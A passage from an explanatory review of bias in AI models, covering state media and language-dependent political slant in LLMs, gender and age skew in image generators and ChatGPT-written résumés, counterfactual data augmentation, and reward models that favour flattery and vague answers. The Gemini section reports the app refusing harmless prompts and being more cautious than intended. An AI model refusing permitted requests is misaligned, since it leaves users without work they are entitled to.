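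The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

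State media is one of several possible reasons for the difference, and the audit cannot separate them. Chinese writers may describe their government favourably because they support it or because they fear punishment for criticising it, and censors remove some of the criticism they do publish. In the training experiment, even general web pages without the state material made Llama's answers more favourable.

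The comparison uses English as the reference, but English-language coverage of China has its own slant, so a gap between the Chinese and English answers does not show which is closer to the truth. The same gap could appear if the Chinese answers were accurate and the English ones too harsh.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with real users' prompts. It used 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that 1.7 per cent of WildChat's Chinese conversations begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 29 asked a question. A slant in that writing could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

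### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a national language, so that text in the language comes mainly from one country. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions about its leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, published by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

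The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when asked in the local language rather than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern was the same when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. It did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States in these languages, so the models were not simply more positive about all governments in some languages.

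The study does not show that state media caused the difference. Governments that control newspapers often also punish people for criticising them on social media, which would make ordinary people's writing more favourable to those governments. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two lowest categories, and they include places as different as India and Turkmenistan.

The models in these audits are now old, so Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the country audit on newer models. Every newer model still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. Across 38 countries, local-language answers tended to be more favourable relative to English ones where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases. The pattern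 is therefore unlikely to be specific to older models, but the causal evidence still comes from the experiments with Llama.

### How much state media there is in smaller languages

Waight and colleagues expect state media to have the most influence in languages that have little web text and are spoken mainly in one country. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much state media appears in the web text of such languages. In FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text for training language models, they found 118 million articles in 114 languages from the websites of known state outlets.

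Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of all pages in each language that came from state-controlled outlets, calculated from their figures.

| Language | All state media | Controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
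| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A controlled outlet does not necessarily support the government of its readers' country. The list Li and colleagues used classifies Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as controlled because it changed the rating of their American parent agency in 2025. Both publish for audiences abroad, so some controlled pages in Uyghur or Belarusian may criticise the local authorities.

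Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages. Their share of state media jumped recently mainly because independent outlets blocked the software that collects web pages. Li and colleagues did not measure controlled outlets' share of all news, which would be more relevant to questions about politics.

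### Training data or the developer's decisions

A model's answers about a government can also depend on who developed the model. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) in four policy areas. The models came from OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the researchers tested them over three days in March 2025.

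The models did not consistently rate their own countries' leaders more favourably. Mistral's model rated Emmanuel Macron no higher than the other models did, and DeepSeek's consistently rated Macron above Xi. However, DeepSeek's model rated Xi higher than the other three did, and it rated both Xi and China more favourably in simplified Chinese than in English. Chang and colleagues think DeepSeek's model probably picked up Western views from its English training data, with some moderation in favour of China and Russia.

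Waight and colleagues also compared models and judged DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. The two results are compatible because DeepSeek's model can rate Xi below Macron and still rate him higher than other models do.

DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable than GPT-4o in both English and Chinese, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the whole explanation. Post-training may also contribute, since fine-tuning can introduce skews that were absent after pretraining, as it did with Japan. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to rate Xi, its written reasoning included a plan to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, although its answer then pledged support for his leadership. They interpret the plan as evidence of a rule set by the developer, but a model could also learn such caution from its training text.

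They also tested whether a favourable view makes a model more likely to accept false praise. They told models to hold a given opinion of a leader, then asked the models whether they agreed with false statements, such as that Putin rides bears. The models agreed more with false praise when the assigned opinion was more favourable. This shows that the models can play a consistent role, but it provides little evidence about opinions they acquire in training.

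### Why blocking websites removes so little

A developer who blocked government and news websites would miss most of the state media in the CulturaX training data, because only 12.2 per cent of the documents that matched state media came from known Chinese government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches supplied less than 1 per cent of the total. They included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

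Blocking the same government and news sites would remove 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents, but only about 2.6 per cent of the removed documents would be matched ones. Matched documents would still make up about 1.56 per cent of the remaining data, down from 1.64 per cent. These calculations assume that documents with missing web addresses resemble the rest. The researchers' list of sites is also incomplete, so a better list would catch somewhat more.

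The large dataset of state media has the same limitation. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent to state material by wording. The two teams used different web collections and different lists of state material, but part of the gap probably comes from state media text that has spread to other sites. The figures for smaller languages may therefore be too low as well.

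Searching for the wording itself would find more, but deleting every match would remove too much, because most matched pages only partly overlap with the state material and many combine several unrelated items. A developer could delete just the copied passages, but this would still remove quotations that a critic was discussing. A model also needs some official text to explain a government's position. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules influence models too, and few people would want to remove those schedules.

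These filters cannot restore what censors deleted or what people were afraid to write. The general web text in the Llama experiment made answers about China more favourable even though it excluded the known state material. Adding independent reporting in the same language might help more, and a developer could pay for access to outlets that block automated collection. Neither Waight and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

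Even if state media were removed from the training data, a model could still encounter it when searching for information. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state outlets and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. In half of the 16 combinations of model and search method, the articles made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia. When a model read only outlets from the country associated with the question's language, its answers moved towards that country's claims, especially if the articles were in English. Searching the outlets of all the countries involved made the answers more consistent across languages, but also made them agree least with Wikipedia.

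## Women and men in generated images and résumés

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online pictures, videos and text present women as younger than men, although official figures show no such age gap in the US workforce.

The researchers used nearly 1.4 million images and videos. About half were Google Images results for 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender of each face and placed its age in one of seven groups. In searches that did not mention gender, women were rated an average of 0.37 of an age group younger than men.

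Judges might assume that women are younger, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with known dates of birth. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These ages are real, so the gap comes from who becomes famous and who gets photographed. A model trained on the photographs would still learn to associate women with being younger.

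The comparison with official figures is less detailed, because the US census publishes ages by gender for broad industries but not for individual occupations. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every year the researchers checked, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older.

Such pictures may also affect what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for a picture of an occupation and then estimated the average age of people who do that job. Those who picked a woman's picture gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who picked a man's. The participants chose the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs may explain part of the gap.

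### Résumés written and scored by ChatGPT

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations. They gave the applicants 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and requested 20 résumés for each name in each occupation, or 34,560 in total. They also analysed about 5,000 résumés for which they did not supply a name, bringing the total to 39,560.

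Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model assigned the applicant's gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, which could reflect their longer experience. Better evidence of bias is that each year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 20 years that adds up to 0.8 points, which is small but could change the order of applicants with close scores. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. ChatGPT had also written the résumés, so those for men and women may have differed in more than age.

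Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies the age gap. It does relative to the census, where the gap is about zero. But ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years is smaller than the gap in any of the three celebrity collections, so the model may have reproduced only part of the skew in its unpublished training data. The researchers also examined GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model trained on web pages, and found that the kinds of people it associates with men are mostly those it associates with older ages (a correlation of 0.87).

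### Jobs and everyday activities in generated pictures

A résumé can leave gender open, but a realistic picture of a person usually suggests one, even when the prompt does not. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared the proportions of women and men in generated pictures with those in the US workforce. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. They wrote five prompts for each job, none of which mentioned gender, and used software to classify the people in the pictures as men or women. They classed ten of the jobs as historically female: the nine in which women hold most of the posts, and cleaning, in which they estimate that 46 per cent of workers are women.

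The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the pictures fell short of their share of the workforce.

| Version | Men in pictures | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall, ten historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the average shortfall as 20 to 46 points, but across all 20 jobs the range is 20 to 31. Women make up 74 per cent of teachers in the official figures and 17 per cent of the teachers SD 2.1 generated. SD 3 Medium did better than the earlier versions almost entirely because it showed more women in the historically female jobs. In the other ten jobs, about 95 per cent of its pictures still showed men.

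Women's average share across the 20 jobs is about 50 per cent, so the overall shortfall would be nearly the same if the pictures were compared with an even split instead of women's actual shares. The choice of comparison matters much more for a single job. All four versions showed construction workers as men at least 97 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual 96 per cent but far from an even split.

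Some of the workforce figures are also doubtful. The figure for cleaners combines janitors, about 29 per cent of whom are women, with housekeepers, about 89 per cent of whom are women. The figure for scientists covers both physicists, a small minority of whom are women, and psychologists, a large majority of whom are. The classifying software is another weakness, because Gupta and Brown set it to label every picture even if it found no clear face. One of them checked only 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 48.

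In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated 3.2 million images from 3,217 prompts. The prompts covered activities, places and objects as well as jobs, and described "a person" or used a similar neutral term. The researchers discarded images that showed no recognisable man or woman, or showed both, which left 2,293,295.

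Girrbach and colleagues tested five open models, which produced mostly men, especially when the prompt named a place. Women made up about 88 per cent of the people shown caring for babies and 83 per cent of those shopping, but only 3 per cent of those mowing lawns and 9 per cent of those playing computer games. Some of these differences reflect how people really divide housework, but others don't. The researchers cite work that finds the typical male gamer to be more a stereotype than a fact. For most activities they had no official figures on women's share to compare with, so the results show association bias but not how far each figure departs from reality.

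### Tests of commercial generators

Both of these large studies cover open models, but many people use generators from companies such as Google and OpenAI. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the latest versions available in late January 2026, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. He entered four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times in each. Google's model mostly produced women and OpenAI's mostly produced men. More than 96 per cent of the people in both models' images appeared white.

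So not all models generally draw more men than women. But Balestri's prompts mentioned no jobs, and a model that usually draws "a person" as a woman could still draw nearly all engineers as men.

The tests of how commercial generators depict jobs are much smaller. Gupta and Brown used GPT-image-1, a predecessor of GPT Image 1.5, to make 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men appeared in all of the pictures of construction workers but in 80 per cent of those of programmers, compared with 97 to 100 per cent of programmers for the Stable Diffusion versions. With 20 pictures per job, each percentage could be off by about 20 points.

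*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports on 134 pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, two for each of 67 occupations. Men appeared in 82.1 per cent of pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7 per cent when it described the work instead. One picture per prompt is weak evidence about any single occupation, but the overall difference suggests that the association with men comes partly from the job title.

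### How much the captions explain

Measuring how much of the skew comes from training data requires knowing who appears in the training pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Software found 199.9 million people who were shown large enough to classify, and classified 42 per cent as men and 35 per cent as women. The rest were unclear, or their part of the picture included people of both genders.

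Men appear more often than women in this collection, but not more favourably. Excluding neutral captions, 33 per cent of captions for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for pictures of women. Words about crime appeared with men 57 per cent more often than expected from men's share of the pictures.

About 45 per cent of the people whom the software could classify as a man or a woman were women. The pictures of jobs were much more skewed, so the overall count cannot explain them on its own. The researchers therefore looked at 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it and calculated the share that showed women, leaving out pictures with both men and women.

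The researchers compared these shares with the behaviour of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, and they tested versions trained on LAION-400M. They used Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable pictures per word. It was trained on a larger LAION collection, which they expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

R², the share of the variation between words that a straight line can predict, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.63 and 0.64. The models thus generally favoured women for words that appeared more often with women in the data.

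According to the paper's summary, a linear fit predicts 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias in the models. This figure is an R², which measures how well the fit accounts for differences between words and ignores any shift that affects all of them equally. If a model showed women 20 points less often than the data for every word, R² would still be 1. The result is also a correlation, because nobody changed the data and retrained the models. For both reasons, the figure does not show that the data caused 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

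### The amplification paradox

A generator can follow its data closely from word to word and still appear to exaggerate the skew. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined why this happens in an early version of Stable Diffusion. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in generated pictures, *G*, with the percentage in training pictures, *T*. They defined amplification as

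|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

so that a positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split. Women were about 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent of those in the generated ones. The formula gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

This is puzzling, because training should make a model match its data. The explanation is that people writing captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68 per cent of captions for female mechanics mentioned their gender, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" most resembles the captions that leave gender out, and those mostly accompany pictures of men.

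For engineers, women appeared in 40 per cent of the training pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10 per cent of the others. When a prompt leaves gender out, the model's output should be compared with the 10 per cent, which it matched exactly. The average across all the training pictures would be higher, at 25 per cent if half the captions mentioned gender.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts.

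| Training captions | Average amplification, points |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 |
| Worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Worded most like the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

They also used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look a little less biased than it is, because many of these captions state the person's gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98.4 per cent of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

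Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing the generated pictures with the wrong part of the training data. Some remained even in the closest comparison, particularly for the prompt "a portrait photo of" someone, where it was 8.72 points. The study also left out occupations whose training pictures leaned towards men and generated pictures towards women, or the reverse. The output is equally unbalanced whichever comparison is used, since a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten.

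The paradox also matters for rebalancing. A developer could add pictures of women engineers until they make up half the total. But if every new caption contains "female engineer", the model may still draw men when the prompt is only "engineer". Developers therefore have to consider how captions are worded as well as who is in the pictures.

### Changing the skew without changing the model

The settings used to generate pictures can also affect the proportion of women in them, much as temperature changes how often a chatbot names the most popular hotel. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the settings for this process without changing the trained models.

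One setting, the guidance scale *w*, controls how strongly the software pushes the picture towards the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = with prompt + *w* × (with prompt − without prompt)

Guidance can amplify a gender imbalance, as an idealised example shows. Suppose an image model without guidance draws 80 per cent of lawyers as men, odds of 4 to 1, and draws men and women equally often when it has no prompt. A guidance scale of 1 then squares the odds to 16 to 1, so 94 per cent of the lawyers are men. Halving a language model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 would sharpen an 80/20 split by the same amount. This calculation only roughly describes real generators.

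Roos and colleagues tested guidance on small models that they trained on deliberately skewed data. In one set of photographs, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The models' pictures were more skewed than the training data when guidance was high, and less skewed when guidance was low and the models used few steps.

The number of steps also mattered in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the share of men among pictures of lawyers rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased. Picture quality, as scored by software, soon stopped improving, but the skew kept growing. The researchers suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which let the model produce rarer kinds of picture. They did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this result does not show that the model amplified a skew in the data.

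Gupta and Brown used 30 steps and the same guidance scale for every version of Stable Diffusion, so the differences between versions might have been larger or smaller at other settings. But even the number of steps that came closest to an even split left about 95 per cent of the lawyers male, so changing that setting alone could not correct the skew.

### Asking for diversity

Users of commercial generators usually cannot change the training data or these settings, but they can change the prompt. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* with five generators and five occupations. They made ten pictures with a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with added instructions, including "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". At least two people labelled each picture.

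The table shows the percentage of women before and after the researchers added the instructions.

| Generator | Chief executive | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
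| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image (xAI) | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

The instructions changed many of the results but did not reliably balance them. Of the 25 combinations, eight moved closer to an even split, eight moved further away and nine stayed just as far from it. Grok-2, for example, replaced ten male chief executives with ten female ones. The average share of women across all combinations rose from 52 to 75 per cent. The plain prompts' average had looked balanced only because female nurses and teachers offset male engineers and athletes.

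The results for race were similar. SDXL Turbo's teachers changed from all white to all Asian, and its nurses from all white to all Black. With ten pictures per combination and no significance tests, the smaller changes in the table could easily be chance, but a change in all ten pictures is unlikely to be.

The wording of the instruction may be part of the problem. It calls for diversity across a batch, but the sample code that Raza and colleagues published requests a single picture. A generator that makes each picture separately can only make each person less typical of the job, not balance the batch. If it does so in the same way every time, the pictures are as uniform as before.

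Software outside the model can track the proportions and specify each person in the prompt, as Nizam and Davis's software does. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion almost always followed captions that stated gender, which suggests that this approach could work well for gender. Someone still has to choose the target proportions, and the software has to detect when a prompt already specifies who should appear.

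### What went wrong with Gemini

In February 2024, Google applied a correction too widely in its Gemini app, which had begun generating pictures of people about three weeks earlier with a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that users found the app produced historically false pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The app also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

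In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

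Raghavan does not say in his post whether the tuning changed the model, rewrote users' prompts, or both. Either method could cause the same error by applying one target distribution to every request. Present-day football players and German soldiers of the 1940s need different reference distributions, and the one for the soldiers is a matter of historical record. A prompt for "a Black teacher" or "a white veterinarian", two of Raghavan's examples, already specifies the person's race, so there is no reason to vary it. He agreed that Gemini should draw what the user asked for.

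Many prompts are harder to classify because their wording doesn't make clear what the user wants. A user who asks for a surgeon in 1900 may want an accurate picture, which would probably show a man, or may be illustrating a story about one of the few women in the profession.

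## Adding gender-swapped sentences to training text

New prompts and settings can change who appears in a picture, but not the associations the model has learned. A developer can change those by editing the training data so that, for instance, women appear as engineers as often as men do. Counterfactual data augmentation does this for text by adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. Unlike giving existing examples more weight, it works even if the original text mentions no women engineers.

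### How the swap works

The developer needs a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". A program replaces each listed word with its partner and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. "The engineer said she had checked her design" becomes "The engineer said he had checked his design", which is equally natural. A word list is not enough even for this sentence, because "her" becomes "his" here but "him" in "The manager thanked her". The program therefore also has to work out each word's grammatical role.

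Other sentences swap badly. "She was pregnant with her first child" becomes "He was pregnant with his first child". The grammar is correct, but a model that learned to associate pregnancy equally with men and women would be worse at answering medical questions. "Queen Elizabeth addressed her ministers" becomes "King Elizabeth addressed his ministers", which doesn't refer to a real person. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, treats a swap as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, such as by changing a historical person's gender.

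The program can either add the swapped sentence or replace the original with it. Suppose 100 sentences about engineers contain "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times.

| Change to the text | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 100 | 100 |
| Replace a random half of the sentences | about 50 | about 50 |
| Replace every sentence | 20 | 80 |

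Replacing every sentence with its gender-swapped version reverses the skew, but it can make sense as further training for a model that has already learned from the original text. Adding swapped copies and replacing half the sentences both produce an equal split for every occupation, regardless of the actual share of women in it. If the target were 25 per cent women, the program would swap only 5 of the 80 sentences with "he".

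### Names and grammar

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and another team independently developed a similar one. Lu and colleagues tested it on software that works out which words refer to the same person. The software should link "doctor" to "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late" as strongly as it links "doctor" to "she" in the swapped sentence. Adding gender-swapped sentences to one system's training text reduced the average difference in link strength across occupations by 66 per cent, while its accuracy score barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4.

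In a small language model, the simplest swaps reduced bias by 85 per cent and a more careful version by 46 per cent. The bias test favoured the simplest swaps because it used the same ones.

The careful version left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that it would not turn Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out that this exception can make a bias worse. The program copies a sentence such as "Tom is a powerful executive" unchanged, so the text then links a man with the job twice. Suppose that eight sentences are about named male executives and two are about unnamed female ones. Copying the first eight unchanged and adding swapped versions of the other two gives 20 sentences, 18 of them about men, which raises men's share from 80 to 90 per cent. The share would not rise if the unnamed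 executives were mostly men.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped first names too, pairing names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. They also tried replacing a random half of the documents with gender-swapped versions instead of adding swapped copies, because adding copies makes nearly every word occur an even number of times, unlike in natural writing. They tested these changes on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Only the methods that swapped names weakened indirect associations, such as a link between football and business that arises because both are associated with men.

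Swapping names has a drawback that matters more for today's language models, because they also learn facts from their training text. If the program replaces the name of a scientist called Amy in a random half of the documents about her, those documents will credit her work to somebody else.

The word list can also cause errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example in which Amy's Bachelor of Science degree becomes Frank's "Spinster of Science", because the list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster". The error rate depends on the text and the list. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked by hand (4.4 per cent) were incorrect. Most of these had the wrong pronoun, such as "she" for a man whose name the program had not changed.

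Languages with grammatical gender need more changes. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta", so the article and the adjective have to change along with the noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote software that does this in four steps:

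1. It analyses the sentence's grammar.
2. It changes the gender of one noun.
3. It works out which other words have to agree with that noun.
4. It gives those words their new endings.

The researchers trained language models on the four-step software's output in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Their measure of stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5, with reductions ranging from a factor of 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple swapping did not reduce stereotyping in every language, and the Spanish model trained this way learned bad grammar. It gave the incorrect "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". The four-step software also makes mistakes. If a sentence calls a man an engineer and a writer, the software may change only one of the two nouns.

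More recent methods use a language model to improve the swapped sentences. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that simple swaps harm a model's language ability because the resulting text is unlike its pretraining data. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then removed the sentences that were most ambiguous to the smaller model they were correcting. They report less bias with no loss of language ability, but the largest model they corrected had only about a billion parameters.

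Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the Amy and Frank example, a language model kept Amy's Bachelor of Science but changed her Bachelor of Nursing to a master's degree for Frank.

### The BabyLM experiment

Testing a change to pretraining data means training a new model, which is expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reduced the cost by using a small model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on limited text. The model's training text has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered, and includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Words for men make up 2.07 per cent of the text, and words for women 1.03 per cent. The model learns by filling in missing words, as does BERT, a well-known older model. Training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared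 with over 500 for BERT.

The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which enlarged the text by about 59 per cent. They then trained the model from scratch and tracked two scores. The performance score averaged three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. The bias score averaged two tests of how often the model prefers a stereotype to an alternative that contradicts it, where 50 per cent means no overall preference.

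The model trained with the swapped copies learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up later in training. Its bias score stopped growing, unlike that of the model trained on the original text. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

As a control, the researchers trained another model on the original text plus unchanged copies of randomly chosen sentences, equal in number to the swapped ones. Performance fell by as much as it had with the swapped copies, but bias fell only slightly. Repetition and a larger corpus therefore cannot explain most of the reduction in bias.

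The control also rules out the possibility that the swapped copies appeared to reduce bias only by making the model worse at language. Worse language ability could improve the bias score because a model that understood nothing would choose at random and score about 50 per cent, which is the ideal result. The control model lost as much performance as the one trained with swapped copies but remained more biased.

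The loss of performance probably came from the extra copies rather than from strange sentences about pregnant men. The researchers compared all the models over the same 140,000 training steps, which allow 20 passes through the original text but only about 12.6 through text that is 59 per cent larger. The models trained on the enlarged text therefore saw many of the original sentences fewer times.

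The control copied sentences of every kind, but the swapped copies all came from sentences with gendered words, so they increased the proportion of text about people. A control that copied those same sentences without swapping them would have better isolated the effect of the swap.

Trhlik and colleagues also tried replacing text instead of adding to it. They used a language model to change the gender or race of people in 84.9 per cent of the passages, nearly always the gender. This reduced bias more than adding swapped copies did, and slightly improved performance. The rewritten text was also more varied and covered race as well as gender, so the improvement may not have come from avoiding duplication.

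Another experiment removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39 per cent of the text. This reduced bias more than removing the same number of other sentences did. This measure of bias can therefore depend on what a text says about people as well as on how often it mentions each group.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Trhlik and colleagues applied about eight other methods of reducing bias to both their small model and BERT after pretraining. They compared the resulting changes in bias and performance using canonical correlation, which weights each model's measurements to make the correlation between the two models as strong as possible. The result was 0.981, where 1 is a perfect match, but canonical correlation tends to be high when so few methods are compared. A different BabyLM model, trained for far longer, reached only 0.796.

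The researchers also found that better-performing models tend to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.833 across nine BabyLM models and 0.753 across 16 standard ones. The two groups share this pattern, but that doesn't show that changing their pretraining data would affect them in the same way. The rewriting experiment is more direct evidence that it would, because its results were similar to those other researchers had published for RoBERTa, a BERT-style model that took about 800 times as much compute to train.

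BERT and RoBERTa are old models that fill in missing words instead of writing answers. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLM models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models. They do not consider BabyLM models a substitute for models that write text.

### Correcting the models that score answers

In post-training, developers often use a reward model to score an assistant's answers, so a fault in the reward model can spread to the assistant. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used counterfactual examples to correct five such faults: preferences for long answers, lists, jargon, flattery and vague claims. These faults concern style, not how a model treats groups of people.

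To measure each fault, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add that fault, such as vagueness, while keeping them otherwise similar. For each fault, they compared the reward models' choices on 100 pairs of answers with the majority choice of three human judges. On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4 per cent of the pairs.

The reward models had learned from pairs of answers, one that people had chosen and one they had rejected. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the fault and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones. The average gap between how often the models preferred the faulty answers and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent, but it did not fall for every fault.

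| Fault | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vague claims | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

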